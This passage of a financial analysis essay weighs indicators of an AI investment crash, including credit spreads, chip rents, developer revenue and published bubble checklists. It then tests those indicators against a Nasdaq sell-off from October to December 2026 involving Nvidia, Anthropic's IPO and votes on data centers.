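A second signal of equal strength, independent of the first, would appear in 70% of the 14 remaining crash cases and 35% of the 28 others. That leaves 9.8 of each, so the chance of a crash rises to 50%. "Independent" means that the second signal is as likely to appear with the first as without it, both among cases that end in a crash and among those that don't.

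| Evidence | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| No information about signals | 20% |
| One signal appears | 33% |
| Two independent signals appear | 50% |
| A second signal appears, but it always follows the first | 33% |
| One signal appears and an independent one stays quiet | 19% |
| One signal stays quiet and there is no other | 10% |

People tend to overlook the last two rows. The absence of a warning from one indicator is evidence against a crash, and here it cancels out a warning from another.

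The 70% and 35% are invented. Nobody has observed enough technology booms to measure these rates for credit spreads or chip rental prices, so the calculation is useful mainly for avoiding large mistakes.

### Which AI indicators share a cause

The most likely mistake is counting the same bad news several times. In mid-October CoreWeave's shares and bonds fell, and Ma notes that the cost of insuring its debt surged. All three movements reflected doubts about whether CoreWeave could pay its debts, so they should count as one warning.

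| Shared cause | Indicators that tend to move together |
|---|---|
| Lenders' willingness to take risks | Neoclouds' credit spreads, default insurance and share prices; postponed bond and share sales |
| Supply of chips compared with demand | Spot rents, contract prices, resale values, delivery times |
| Hyperscalers' orders | Their spending forecasts, Nvidia's revenue, memory prices |
| Customers' spending | Developers' revenue, Ramp's spending data, cancellations |
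| Government action after an incident | Withdrawn models, delayed releases |

The groups of indicators also affect one another. If chip rents fall and neoclouds' credit spreads widen a month later, the lower rents probably caused the wider spreads, which therefore add little new evidence. In mid-October, however, CoreWeave's bonds fell while the rent for Nvidia's B200 chip was still rising, so falling rents can't explain the lenders' worry.

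A general rise in interest rates can also set off several groups of indicators at once, which is another reason to subtract the movement of the whole market.

### The false alarms since 2023

Every alarm in the table led some investors to ask whether the boom was over. Each fall is the drop in the Nasdaq Composite from its previous high to its low, except that the DeepSeek fall starts from the day before the news. The last column compares the low with the index's close of 24,187 on December 4, 2026, as reported by the Chinese news site 每经网.

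| Alarm | Low | Fall | Recovered | Gain missed by selling at the low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising bond yields and tighter limits on chip sales to China | October 26, 2023 | 12% | December 2023 | 92% |
| Doubts about returns on AI spending, and a sudden rise in the yen | August 7, 2024 | 13% | October 2024 | 49% |
| DeepSeek's cheap Chinese model | January 27, 2025 | 3% | February 2025 | 25% |
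| US tariffs, and reports that Microsoft had cancelled data center leases | April 8, 2025 | 24% | June 2025 | 58% |
| Altman's remark about overexcited investors, and the MIT report | August 21, 2025 | 3% | September 2025 | 15% |
| Burry's attack on chip accounting, and high valuations | November 20, 2025 | 8% | During 2026 | 10% |

The seller would have earned roughly 8% on safe government debt between the DeepSeek fall and December 2026, so the net cost of selling that day was closer to 17% than 25%.

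Selling on every alarm would have been much worse, because moderate mistakes add up quickly. In an unrealistically unlucky case, an investor who sold at all six lows and bought back each time the index had recovered would have ended up with about half as much as one who never sold, not counting interest on the cash.

The cost of a false alarm also depends on when it is measured. Nvidia fell 17% on the day of the DeepSeek news, to about $118, and didn't regain its earlier price until June. On December 4, 2026, it traded at about $139 (Ivanov, 2026, *Nasdaq 100 falls 2.2% as Nvidia drops 7.6% on AI profit doubts*), so someone who sold after the DeepSeek fall had missed a gain of only 17% in almost two years. But 虎嗅网 reports that Nvidia lost 46% in the seven weeks to early December, which implies a peak of roughly $280. At that peak, the same seller had missed a gain of well over 100%.

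The spring 2025 decline came closest to counting as a crash, but the Magnificent Seven fund fell less than chip shares did, so their average decline stayed below the 40% threshold.

More alarms followed in 2026. Ma mentions the war with Iran and a slump in South Korean shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999*, described a sudden fall in the Nasdaq on June 5 that looked like a sign the boom was weakening. In August some investors feared that AI spending had peaked, and in September CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* reported that some analysts thought the long rise was ending. Share prices still reached a record in early October. These alarms can't be called false yet, because their twelve months haven't passed and AI shares have fallen sharply since that record.

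Public warnings have become too common to be of much use as an indicator. 虎嗅网 counted 58 from central banks, international organisations and investment firms in 2025 and 2026, or more than two a month, against fewer than ten in the previous decade. Some will come shortly before any crash, but because warnings appear in every quarter, they don't help distinguish dangerous quarters from safe ones.

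### When a warning is worth acting on

An investor has to weigh the losses avoided by selling before a crash against the gains missed after a false alarm. Greenwood and colleagues' averages give a rough idea of both. Over two years, the industries that crashed returned 53 percentage points less than safe government debt, and the others returned 37 points more. Selling pays on average if:

chance of a crash × 53 > (1 − chance of a crash) × 37

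Selling is justified when the chance is above 41%. In the earlier example, one warning (33%) would not justify selling, but two independent warnings (50%) would.

The limit is approximate. It comes from industries whose shares had at least doubled, and more than half of those crashed, so investors following the rule would have sold all of them immediately. They would have gained about 10 points over two years, which is too little to distinguish from luck with only 40 cases. The limit is also higher for investors who would owe taxes on selling and lower for those who strongly dislike losses. Investors can also sell only some of their shares.

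If a company deciding whether to build a power station for data centers can delay the decision for six months at little cost, one good warning may be reason enough to wait.

### Two published checklists

The Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, published a list of six indicators in November 2025. The Kiplinger column of October 2026 contains a list of 13 signals by Luke Lango, an analyst at the investment advice publisher InvestorPlace.

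| | Brookings | Lango |
|---|---|---|
| Main subjects | AI investment, construction times, adoption, prices, competition, public trust | Debt, vendor financing, share sales, credit spreads, chip orders, empty data centers, cancelled projects |
| Limits set in advance | None | One for each signal, some of them vague |
| Overall result | None | Number of signals "lit", updated weekly |
| Possible bias | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are donors | His publisher sells AI share recommendations |

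The Brookings commentary chose sensible indicators, but its list can't give a warning because it doesn't say what level of any indicator would be worrying. For AI investment, it doesn't even say whether a rise or a fall would be worrying. It cited plans for 2025 of $100 billion at Amazon, $80 billion at Microsoft and $75 billion at Google. The companies' combined forecasts for 2026 are more than twice as high. A reader could take this increase as evidence of confidence or of excess, and the commentary's only criterion is that investment stay "in balance" with potential revenue.

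Lango sorts his signals into three stages: "froth", when money is plentiful; "cracks", when it becomes harder to raise; and "confirmation", when companies cut orders and data centers stand empty. He rates each signal as clear, watch, flashing or triggered, and counts the last two as lit.

Writing down the triggering event beforehand improves on the Brookings list, although some of the limits, such as the one for vendor financing, leave room for argument.

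The total is the weakest part of the checklist. Lango (2026), in *Our 13-Signal AI Bubble Checklist Says the Peak Isn’t Here Yet*, counted seven lit signals in late October. The November 15 update, *Is the AI Bubble About to Burst?* (2026), still counted seven, although the signal for debt-funded spending had moved from flashing to triggered. Both ratings count equally, so the total did not reflect the clearest change of the month.

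Many of the signals also overlap. Going by Lango's own summary, about six of the seven signals lit in November concerned the supply or cost of money: debt-funded spending, vendor financing, record share sales, failed share sales, wider credit spreads and tighter monetary policy. The list counts record share sales as froth and failed ones as cracks, so two nearly opposite outcomes can both count as warnings.

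A count of seven warnings means little without the number of signals that stayed quiet. If all 13 signals were independent and as good as the one in the earlier example, seven warnings alone would raise the chance of a crash from 20% to 97%. Including the six quiet signals brings it down to 24%.

Lango's third stage would also come too late to help most shareholders, as it would have in the dot-com crash. The low data center vacancy rate he reported in October, about 1.4% in North America, therefore offers them little reassurance.

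Neither list has a long enough track record to test whether a count of seven, or ten, precedes a crash. The published scores cover a few weeks. An editor's note on the November version dates the first version to October 2025, but the version with that title is from October 2026 and discusses that month's events.

Lango has a commercial reason to keep readers both worried and invested. He wrote in October and November that he was staying bullish. In August, Lango and Kilhefner (2026) told readers in *The AI Stock 'Peak Spending' Panic Just Lost Its 'Ehrlich Bet'* that it was time to buy AI shares again. A week later, his publisher promoted its "AI Revolution Portfolio" alongside *How the AI Boom Ends* (Remsburg, 2026). Brookings says that donations don't influence its findings. These interests are a reason to check the limits and ratings independently, which is much easier with Lango's list.

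虎嗅网's "temperature index" combines five measures of private investment, including the time between a company's funding rounds and AI's share of American venture capital. On this index, 2026 is easily the hottest year since 2016, even if any one of the five measures is left out. But the index was close to average in 2021, just before technology shares fell by about a third. The 2021 reading might have been higher at the time, because the average now includes the much hotter years that followed.

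### A watch list

The first row of the watch list, the price rise, sets the starting probability at about 20% for a 50% rise and 50% for a 100% rise. The indicators in the next five rows can raise that estimate. The last two rows describe vulnerabilities and should not change it much.

The warnings from credit and chip rents should count as one if either caused the other, and the same applies to the warnings from developers' revenue and paid use. The base rates are for falls in share prices, while the five warnings are mainly about a fall in capital expenditure within 24 months. No similar study exists for capital expenditure, so the base rates are only a rough guide to how likely it is to fall.

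The credit test covers only strong borrowers, and its half-point limit is a matter of judgment. Only the first lead time comes from a study of many cases, and the others are guesses based on earlier booms.

| Indicator | Source | Frequency | Tripwire | Expected lead time | Main way of misreading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price rise | Prices of SOXX and an S&P 500 fund | Daily | SOXX has risen 50% (or 100%) in two years, both in total and above the market | About 6 months to the peak, but anywhere from 0 to 17 | Selling at once |
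| Credit | FINRA bond data; FRED for the average | Daily | For 20 trading days, hyperscalers' average spread is 0.5 points wider than six months earlier, after subtracting the change for all investment-grade bonds | 0–6 months | Mistaking one weak borrower for the industry |
| Chip rents | Ornn or Silicon Data; TrendForce for memory | Daily; quarterly | 30-day average B200 and B300 rents are both 45% below their peaks, and DRAM contract prices have fallen for a quarter | 3–12 months | Mistaking better chips for a glut |
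| Developers' revenue | Anthropic's accounts; press reports on OpenAI | Quarterly | Combined growth is below 10% a quarter for two quarters | 6–12 months | Relying on annualised revenue |
| Paid use | Ramp AI Index | Monthly | For three months, the share of businesses paying is 5% below its peak or their total spending is 10% below | 6–12 months | Mistaking lower prices for lost customers |
| Security incidents | Company and government announcements | As they happen | Models that earned 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue are off the market for 90 days | Unknown | Counting incidents instead of lost revenue |
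| Free cash flow | Hyperscalers' cash flow statements | Quarterly | Two or more are negative over four quarters | Often years | Using it to predict a date |
| Vendor financing | Notes to suppliers' accounts | Quarterly | New loans, investments and guarantees reach a quarter of a supplier's yearly AI sales | Often years | Treating all supplier credit as fake demand |

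## Testing the indicators on the sell-off of October to December 2026

The Nasdaq Composite closed at a record on October 6, 2026, fell 18% by November 20, and had regained just under a third of that loss by December 4, the latest trading day. Nobody yet knows whether this is the start of a crash, but we can already check which of the candidate triggers moved before share prices did.

### The course of the sell-off

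| Date | Event | Nasdaq Composite | Below the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 6 | Record close | 27,600 | – |
| November 4 | Day after the US elections | about 25,740 | 6.8% |
| November 5 | Chip shares plunge | 24,315 | 11.9% |
| November 19 | Anthropic's first day of trading | 23,879 | 13.5% |
| November 20 | Reuters reports on an inquiry into Nvidia's accounting | 22,618 | 18.1% |
| November 27 | End of a week of recovery | 24,130 | 12.6% |
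| December 1 | Recovery continues | 24,800 | 10.1% |
| December 4 | Reports that OpenAI's revenue has stalled | 24,187 | 12.4% |

Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026) suggests that investors were confident on October 6. The head of chipmaker AMD had said demand for computing still exceeded supply, and Nvidia's market value was approaching $6 trillion. But fewer companies were driving the rise in share prices, and 30-year government bonds yielded about 5.65%, close to levels last seen in 2002.

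Chip shares fell well before most others. The fund manager State Street, quoted by Mawson, says they were already 20% below their peak before the elections of November 3, while the wider American market had held up fairly well.

The first very large daily fall came on November 5. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 lost 4.4%, its biggest drop since the tariff announcements of April 2025. The Nasdaq fell 5.5% that day and nearly as much on November 20.

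Stocks then recovered, with the Nasdaq gaining 6.7% in the week to November 27. *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (Troise, 2026) describes that week as Wall Street's best in more than a year. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were still heading for their worst November since 2008, according to *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (Reuters, 2026).

On December 1 Luke Lango, who keeps the 13-signal checklist, argued that bad news no longer caused new lows, a sign that sellers were running out (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December*, 2026). Three days later the Nasdaq fell another 2.4%, though it stayed well above its November 20 close.

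### Nvidia's leadership and accounts

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, a businesswoman suspected of spying for China. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that the Justice Department is investigating over possible breaches of export controls. Huamani and Madhani (2026) report in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* that the department had reached no conclusion about whether she was a spy. President Trump said the attorney general had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang.

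Nvidia's shares opened more than 14% lower on the day of the resignation, but the loss soon shrank to about 7% (Tangermann, 2026, *It's a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia*).

On November 17 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, was investigating Nvidia. On November 20 Reuters reported that the agency was looking at possible accounting issues, and Nvidia's shares fell 14% that day to $125.53 (Ma, 2026, *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*). Reuters couldn't establish which issues the agency was examining, and noted that many such investigations close without action. AFP's *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the inquiry was at an early stage.

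Nvidia's all-time high in October was $239.24, so the shares had lost almost half their value in under seven weeks. The 46% loss that 虎嗅网 reported in early December therefore probably refers to the November low. A 46% fall to the later price would imply a peak of about $280, which Nvidia never reached.

On November 23 Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, five days after ruling out his return. President Trump, who had called for the move, took credit for it. The shares opened at $165.57, nearly a third above their previous close, which added roughly $950 billion to the company's market value.

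One executive is unlikely to be worth that much, especially as his departure had lowered the share price by only about 7% by late morning that day. Investors also learned from the announcement that the government had no national security objection to Huang, which made severe penalties for the company seem less likely. Some buyers may have been short sellers who needed to close their positions.

Senators questioned Huang on December 3 about how Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), Semafor reported the next day that Nvidia was likely to miss the deadline for its quarterly report. Nvidia's shares fell 7.8%, leaving them about 42% below their high.

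A late report could have an innocent explanation, such as extra checks after the change of leadership. If the SEC finds a serious problem, the news will have come after the peak, as it did with the accounting scandals of the dot-com crash, so it could prolong the fall but can't have started it.

### Anthropic's first days of trading

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and began trading on November 19. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The Nasdaq fell 2.3% the same day.

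On the second day the shares lost 8.5%, closing at around $89, so anyone who had bought at the opening price was down 20%. The following week they briefly traded below $83. By early December they were at about $120, 45% above the offer price.

A record share sale in the middle of a sell-off is good evidence that investors will still finance a leading AI developer. It is weaker evidence about AI shares in general, because investors may have sold other AI shares to pay for Anthropic's. By Gabaix and Koijen's disputed estimate, an $81 billion sale would lower share values by about $400 billion. That is about a tenth of the more than $4 trillion that companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost in one week that month, so the sale can explain only a small part of the fall.

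### Votes and pledges to limit data centers

On November 3 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters in ten states decided on local measures about data centers. Nearly all the results favoured restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Midterms Rattled AI Stocks* (2026). Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, counts 41 measures to slow construction, most of which passed. Candidates sceptical of new data centers won in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia, and investors feared that new governors would pause construction.

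Mawson notes that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The share of businesses paying for AI had reached a new high a month earlier, so public hostility was affecting elections before it visibly affected sales.

UBS estimates that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the American capacity expected in 2028, but the actual loss could be much smaller. Suppose companies plan to open 20 gigawatts that year, so that six are at risk. If half of the threatened pauses become law, three gigawatts are affected. If companies find other sites in time for two of those three, the country loses one gigawatt, or 5% of the planned total.

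Even a loss of 30% might not end the investment boom. The five largest cloud companies are on course to spend $1 trillion in 2027, and cutting that by 30% would leave about $700 billion, 7% less than in 2026. This calculation overstates the damage because it applies an American estimate to worldwide spending. Political limits alone look more likely to stop spending from growing than to cut it by a fifth.

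The number of ballot measures is a poor indicator, because a town where nobody plans to build counts as much as one with five large projects. Planned power capacity is better:

1. List the American data centers due to open in the next 24 months, with their location and capacity in megawatts.
2. Mark those that a law or official order prevents from being built for at least 12 months, leaving out projects that can continue under existing permits.
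3. Divide the marked capacity by the total.

A reasonable warning threshold would be 20% of the total. Pledges and proposed laws shouldn't count, though an analyst could track them separately by multiplying each project's capacity by its estimated chance of being halted. The main difficulty is that developers often propose the same project in several places, which inflates the list of planned sites.

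Many of the winning candidates do not take office until January 2027, so few of their pledges could have become binding by December 4. The effect on chipmakers would come later still, because builders install the chips near the end of construction.

### Winners and losers on the worst days

If the cause given in the headlines is right, the companies most exposed to it should have fallen the most. The table gives closing figures where available. The November 4 figures for Vistra, Vertiv and Nvidia are from press reports, and CoreWeave's December 4 figure is from an hour before the close.

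| Date | Cause in the headlines | Large falls | Smaller falls and gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 4 | The election result | Vistra −14%, Vertiv −13%, Nvidia −3% | Some of the biggest technology companies rose; S&P 500 +1.6% |
| November 5 | Limits on data centers | AMD −17.3%, CoreWeave −9.8%, Nvidia −9.3%, GE Vernova −7.5% | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta −2% to −4% |
| November 20 | The SEC's inquiry into Nvidia | Nvidia −14.0%, CoreWeave −12.0%, AMD, Broadcom and Micron over −10% | Walmart +1.5%, consumer staples +0.7% |
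| December 4 | OpenAI's revenue and Nvidia's late report | CoreWeave −12%, AMD −8.0%, Broadcom −7.8%, Nvidia −7.8% | More S&P 500 shares rose than fell |

**November 4** fits the political explanation best. Vistra sells electricity and Vertiv sells power and cooling equipment for data centers, so both would lose business if construction slowed. Shares in some of the large technology companies that pay for the construction rose. A slowdown would let these companies spend less cash and would reduce new competition for the data centers they already own. A fear that customers were losing interest in AI should have hurt the technology companies too.

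**November 5** fits less well. The four hyperscalers again did better than their suppliers and slightly better than the S&P 500. But investors had known the election result for a full trading day, and prices had already dropped overnight in Asia, where South Korea's main index lost 5.3%. Qualcomm and Arm, two other chip companies, had also published disappointing results.

The fall was large for a threat to construction in 2028. At a discount rate of 9%, a one-year delay lowers a payment's present value by about 8%. If limits on data centers delayed 30% of a chipmaker's future payments by a year, its shares should lose about 2.5%. Nvidia lost almost four times as much, and AMD about seven times as much. Investors may have expected far worse than a delay, but something else was probably adding to the selling.

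Funds that use borrowed money probably contributed to the selling. The Council on Foreign Relations gives the example of a fund that aims for three times the daily return of chip shares. If such a fund has $100 of investors' money, it needs $300 of exposure to chip shares. When the shares fall 10%, the fund loses $30, which leaves it with $70 of investors' money and $270 of exposure. It now needs only $210 of exposure, so it has to sell $60 worth, whatever its managers think of AI. Such selling usually ends within days or weeks. The main index of chip shares rose 4.2% the next day, which is consistent with some forced selling.

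The SEC's inquiry explains Nvidia's fall on November 20 much better than it explains the other losses that day. Trouble confined to Nvidia could have helped AMD, its competitor, yet AMD also lost more than 10%. Technology shares fell 7.1% overall, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). Investors may have suspected that any accounting problem involved inflated demand for chips, which would matter to every chipmaker. They may also have simply wanted to reduce their holdings of AI stocks.

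**The fall of December 4** has the best evidence for its cause. Shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, were up 15% in Tokyo that morning but closed down 7% after the *Wall Street Journal* reported on OpenAI's revenue, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). They fell about 19% from that morning price, hours before the weak American jobs figures came out and trading opened in New York.

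Shares in Oracle, which has built data centers for OpenAI, fell to their lowest price in more than three years. AMD and Broadcom, which both agreed in 2025 to supply OpenAI with chips, fell as much as Nvidia did. Nvidia's late report can't easily explain the falls in those two companies' shares. Most shares outside technology held up well, so general fear about the economy is also an unlikely cause.

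### Why same-day explanations are weak evidence

Journalists have to explain a fall in prices within hours, and in a busy industry there is nearly always some bad news to choose from. Suppose newspapers carry a damaging story about AI on 60% of days, and journalists can explain a fall with a story from the same day or the day before. The chance of finding such a story for a randomly chosen day is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. The chance of finding one for each of three randomly chosen days is 59%, even if the stories have no effect on prices.

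Reporters can also use the same event to explain opposite movements. Nvidia rose 2.7% on December 1 as Huang testified before Congress. It fell more than 3% the next day because lawmakers found his explanations unconvincing, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). The election result was likewise reported as good news for most shares on Wednesday and bad news on Thursday. An explanation that works for either direction doesn't help much, although investors can change their minds after studying the details.

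The better evidence comes from prices that changed within minutes or hours of an announcement, as SoftBank's did on December 4 and Nvidia's did on November 23. Which share prices rose and which fell also helps, particularly when rival explanations predict different patterns. Neither kind of evidence identifies what started the decline after October 6, because no single dramatic announcement coincided with its start.

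### Which triggers moved first

The table compares each candidate with the October 6 peak. It adds data center limits, Nvidia's troubles and interest rates to the five original candidates.

| Candidate | What moved | Timing | Tripwire met by December 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | CoreWeave's bonds on October 13–14, and insurance on stronger companies' debt by early November | During the fall, but before its worst days | Probably not |
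| Hardware prices | Chip rents, which peaked between mid-October and November 11 | During | No |
| Monetisation | OpenAI's revenue, which stalled in October and November | During, but public only in December | No |
| Disillusionment | Nothing; paid use and spending reached new highs in October | Not at all | No |
| Security incidents | News of OpenAI's Medicare breach on September 23, then further cases and subpoenas | Before and during | No |
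| Data center limits | Votes on November 3 | During, just before a large fall | Probably not |
| Nvidia's troubles | Huang's resignation and the SEC's inquiry in November | During | None set |
| Interest rates | Long-term government bond yields near their highest since 2002 | Before | None set |

**Credit** weakened after share prices did. Chip shares had already been falling for four trading days when investors sold CoreWeave's bonds heavily. But the bond sell-off came a few weeks before November's much larger falls, which an investor who sold AI shares on October 14 would have avoided. The watch list's own credit test ignores weak borrowers like CoreWeave, which reduces false alarms but means it would have missed this warning.

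**Hardware prices** gave shareholders no warning. The rent for Nvidia's B200 chip was still rising when the company's shares plunged on November 5. Investors seem to have anticipated the later easing in chip rents, or else share prices and rents were unrelated.

On monetisation, OpenAI's revenue stopped growing at about the time share prices peaked. Outsiders didn't know this, so the stall can't explain the selling in October unless some investors had private information or guessed. But it is the most likely trigger of the fall on December 4. If OpenAI had published monthly revenue, investors would have had an early warning.

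**Security incidents** were in the news before the peak, but the Nasdaq rose to a record two weeks after the news of the Medicare breach. No large withdrawal of models followed, and security incidents were not the main explanation for any of the four worst days.

Interest rates are the only candidate indicator that clearly moved before the peak and whose signal did not soon weaken. They may have helped start the decline, as they may have in 2000. But they don't explain its worst days, November 5, November 20 and December 4. The yield on ten-year government bonds fell on all three days, which on its own should have supported share prices.

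None of the five original triggers clearly came first. The votes on data centers seem to have sped up a fall that had already begun, which is also State Street's view.

The fact that no limits were triggered is less reassuring than it seems, because anyone who sets a limit in December already knows how far rents and revenue have moved and can choose one that has not been reached. Most of the limits also concern a fall in capital expenditure within 24 months, so they did not necessarily fail just because they were not triggered in October. Lango's checklist is a somewhat fairer test because he published it before the November falls. Its total stayed at seven lit signals as the market fell.

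### Whether the boom has met any definition of the end

| Outcome | Latest evidence | Met? | Earliest possible confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in share prices | Nasdaq 12% below its record; Nvidia 42% below its high | No | March 2027 |
| Fall in capital expenditure | Over $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84% in a year | No | Late April 2027 |
| Fall in AI revenue | OpenAI flat, Anthropic growing | No | Spring 2027 |
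| Loss of belief | Companies' use of AI still rising in early October | No | Spring 2027 |

**Share prices** came closest to their threshold, which is an average drawdown of 40% across the chip fund SOXX and the Magnificent Seven fund. Even if SOXX had been down 50% on November 20, the Magnificent Seven fund would have needed to be down 30%. Nvidia, about a seventh of that fund, was down 47%, so the other six companies would have needed to be down about 27% on average. The whole Nasdaq was down only 18%, and four of those six had fallen less than the market on November 5. The average drawdown therefore probably stayed below 40%.

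**Companies' spending plans** show no retreat so far, but the most important forecasts, from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, date from October, before the votes on data centers and the worst of the fall. The evidence from after November 5 comes from smaller spenders and suppliers. CoreWeave was still expanding, and SpaceX was still borrowing heavily for chips. On November 18, Nvidia raised its revenue forecast for next year, according to an earlier report linked in *Nvidia's Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia would be unlikely to do that if its largest customers were cancelling orders.

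AI revenue is far from a 10% fall, since Anthropic's growth has more than made up for OpenAI's pause. The measure of belief uses companies' own expectations and requires six months of lower readings, so a change that began in October couldn't meet it yet.

### The start of the end, or another interruption

Someone who thinks the boom is ending can point to the order of events. Chip shares fell first, then the weakest large borrower's bonds, then chip rents and prices on long leases. OpenAI's revenue stalled, and new political limits threatened construction. Several of these problems make one another worse. A developer with flat revenue can't easily sign new leases, and without those leases a neocloud can't easily borrow.

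Strong spending is weak evidence against this argument. In 2000, American technology investment kept growing for about nine months after the Nasdaq peaked. If the same happened this time, spending would keep rising until about the middle of 2027. Nvidia's higher forecast is therefore what we would expect whether or not the market has peaked.

One reason to think the sell-off interrupted the boom rather than ended it is that similar falls have often reversed. The Nasdaq recovered from each of its three large falls between 2023 and 2025, and chip shares fell much further in 2022 and 2025 than the 20% they had fallen before the elections. Much of the fall in November was specific to Nvidia, and the sharp rebound suggests that forced selling had pushed prices too low.

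Investors were also still distinguishing between AI companies. They paid 45% more than the offer price for Anthropic shares while selling Oracle down to a three-year low. If they had lost faith in AI generally, both stocks would probably have fallen.

Brian Levitt, a strategist at the fund manager Invesco, argues that slower construction could make the boom healthier. He thinks investors are lowering the price they will pay for AI but do not doubt the demand for it. That is plausible, although Invesco earns fees from people who stay invested. The three earlier recoveries are also a small sample. Even if each of those falls had a 30% chance of ending the boom, there was still about a one-in-three chance that the boom would survive all three.

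Most of the hyperscalers should give their investment forecasts for 2027 in late January and early February. These forecasts will be the first good test of the two readings. A cut by one company could reflect late deliveries or cheaper memory. Cuts by two or more, without such an explanation, would be the first direct sign that the fall in share prices had affected investment.
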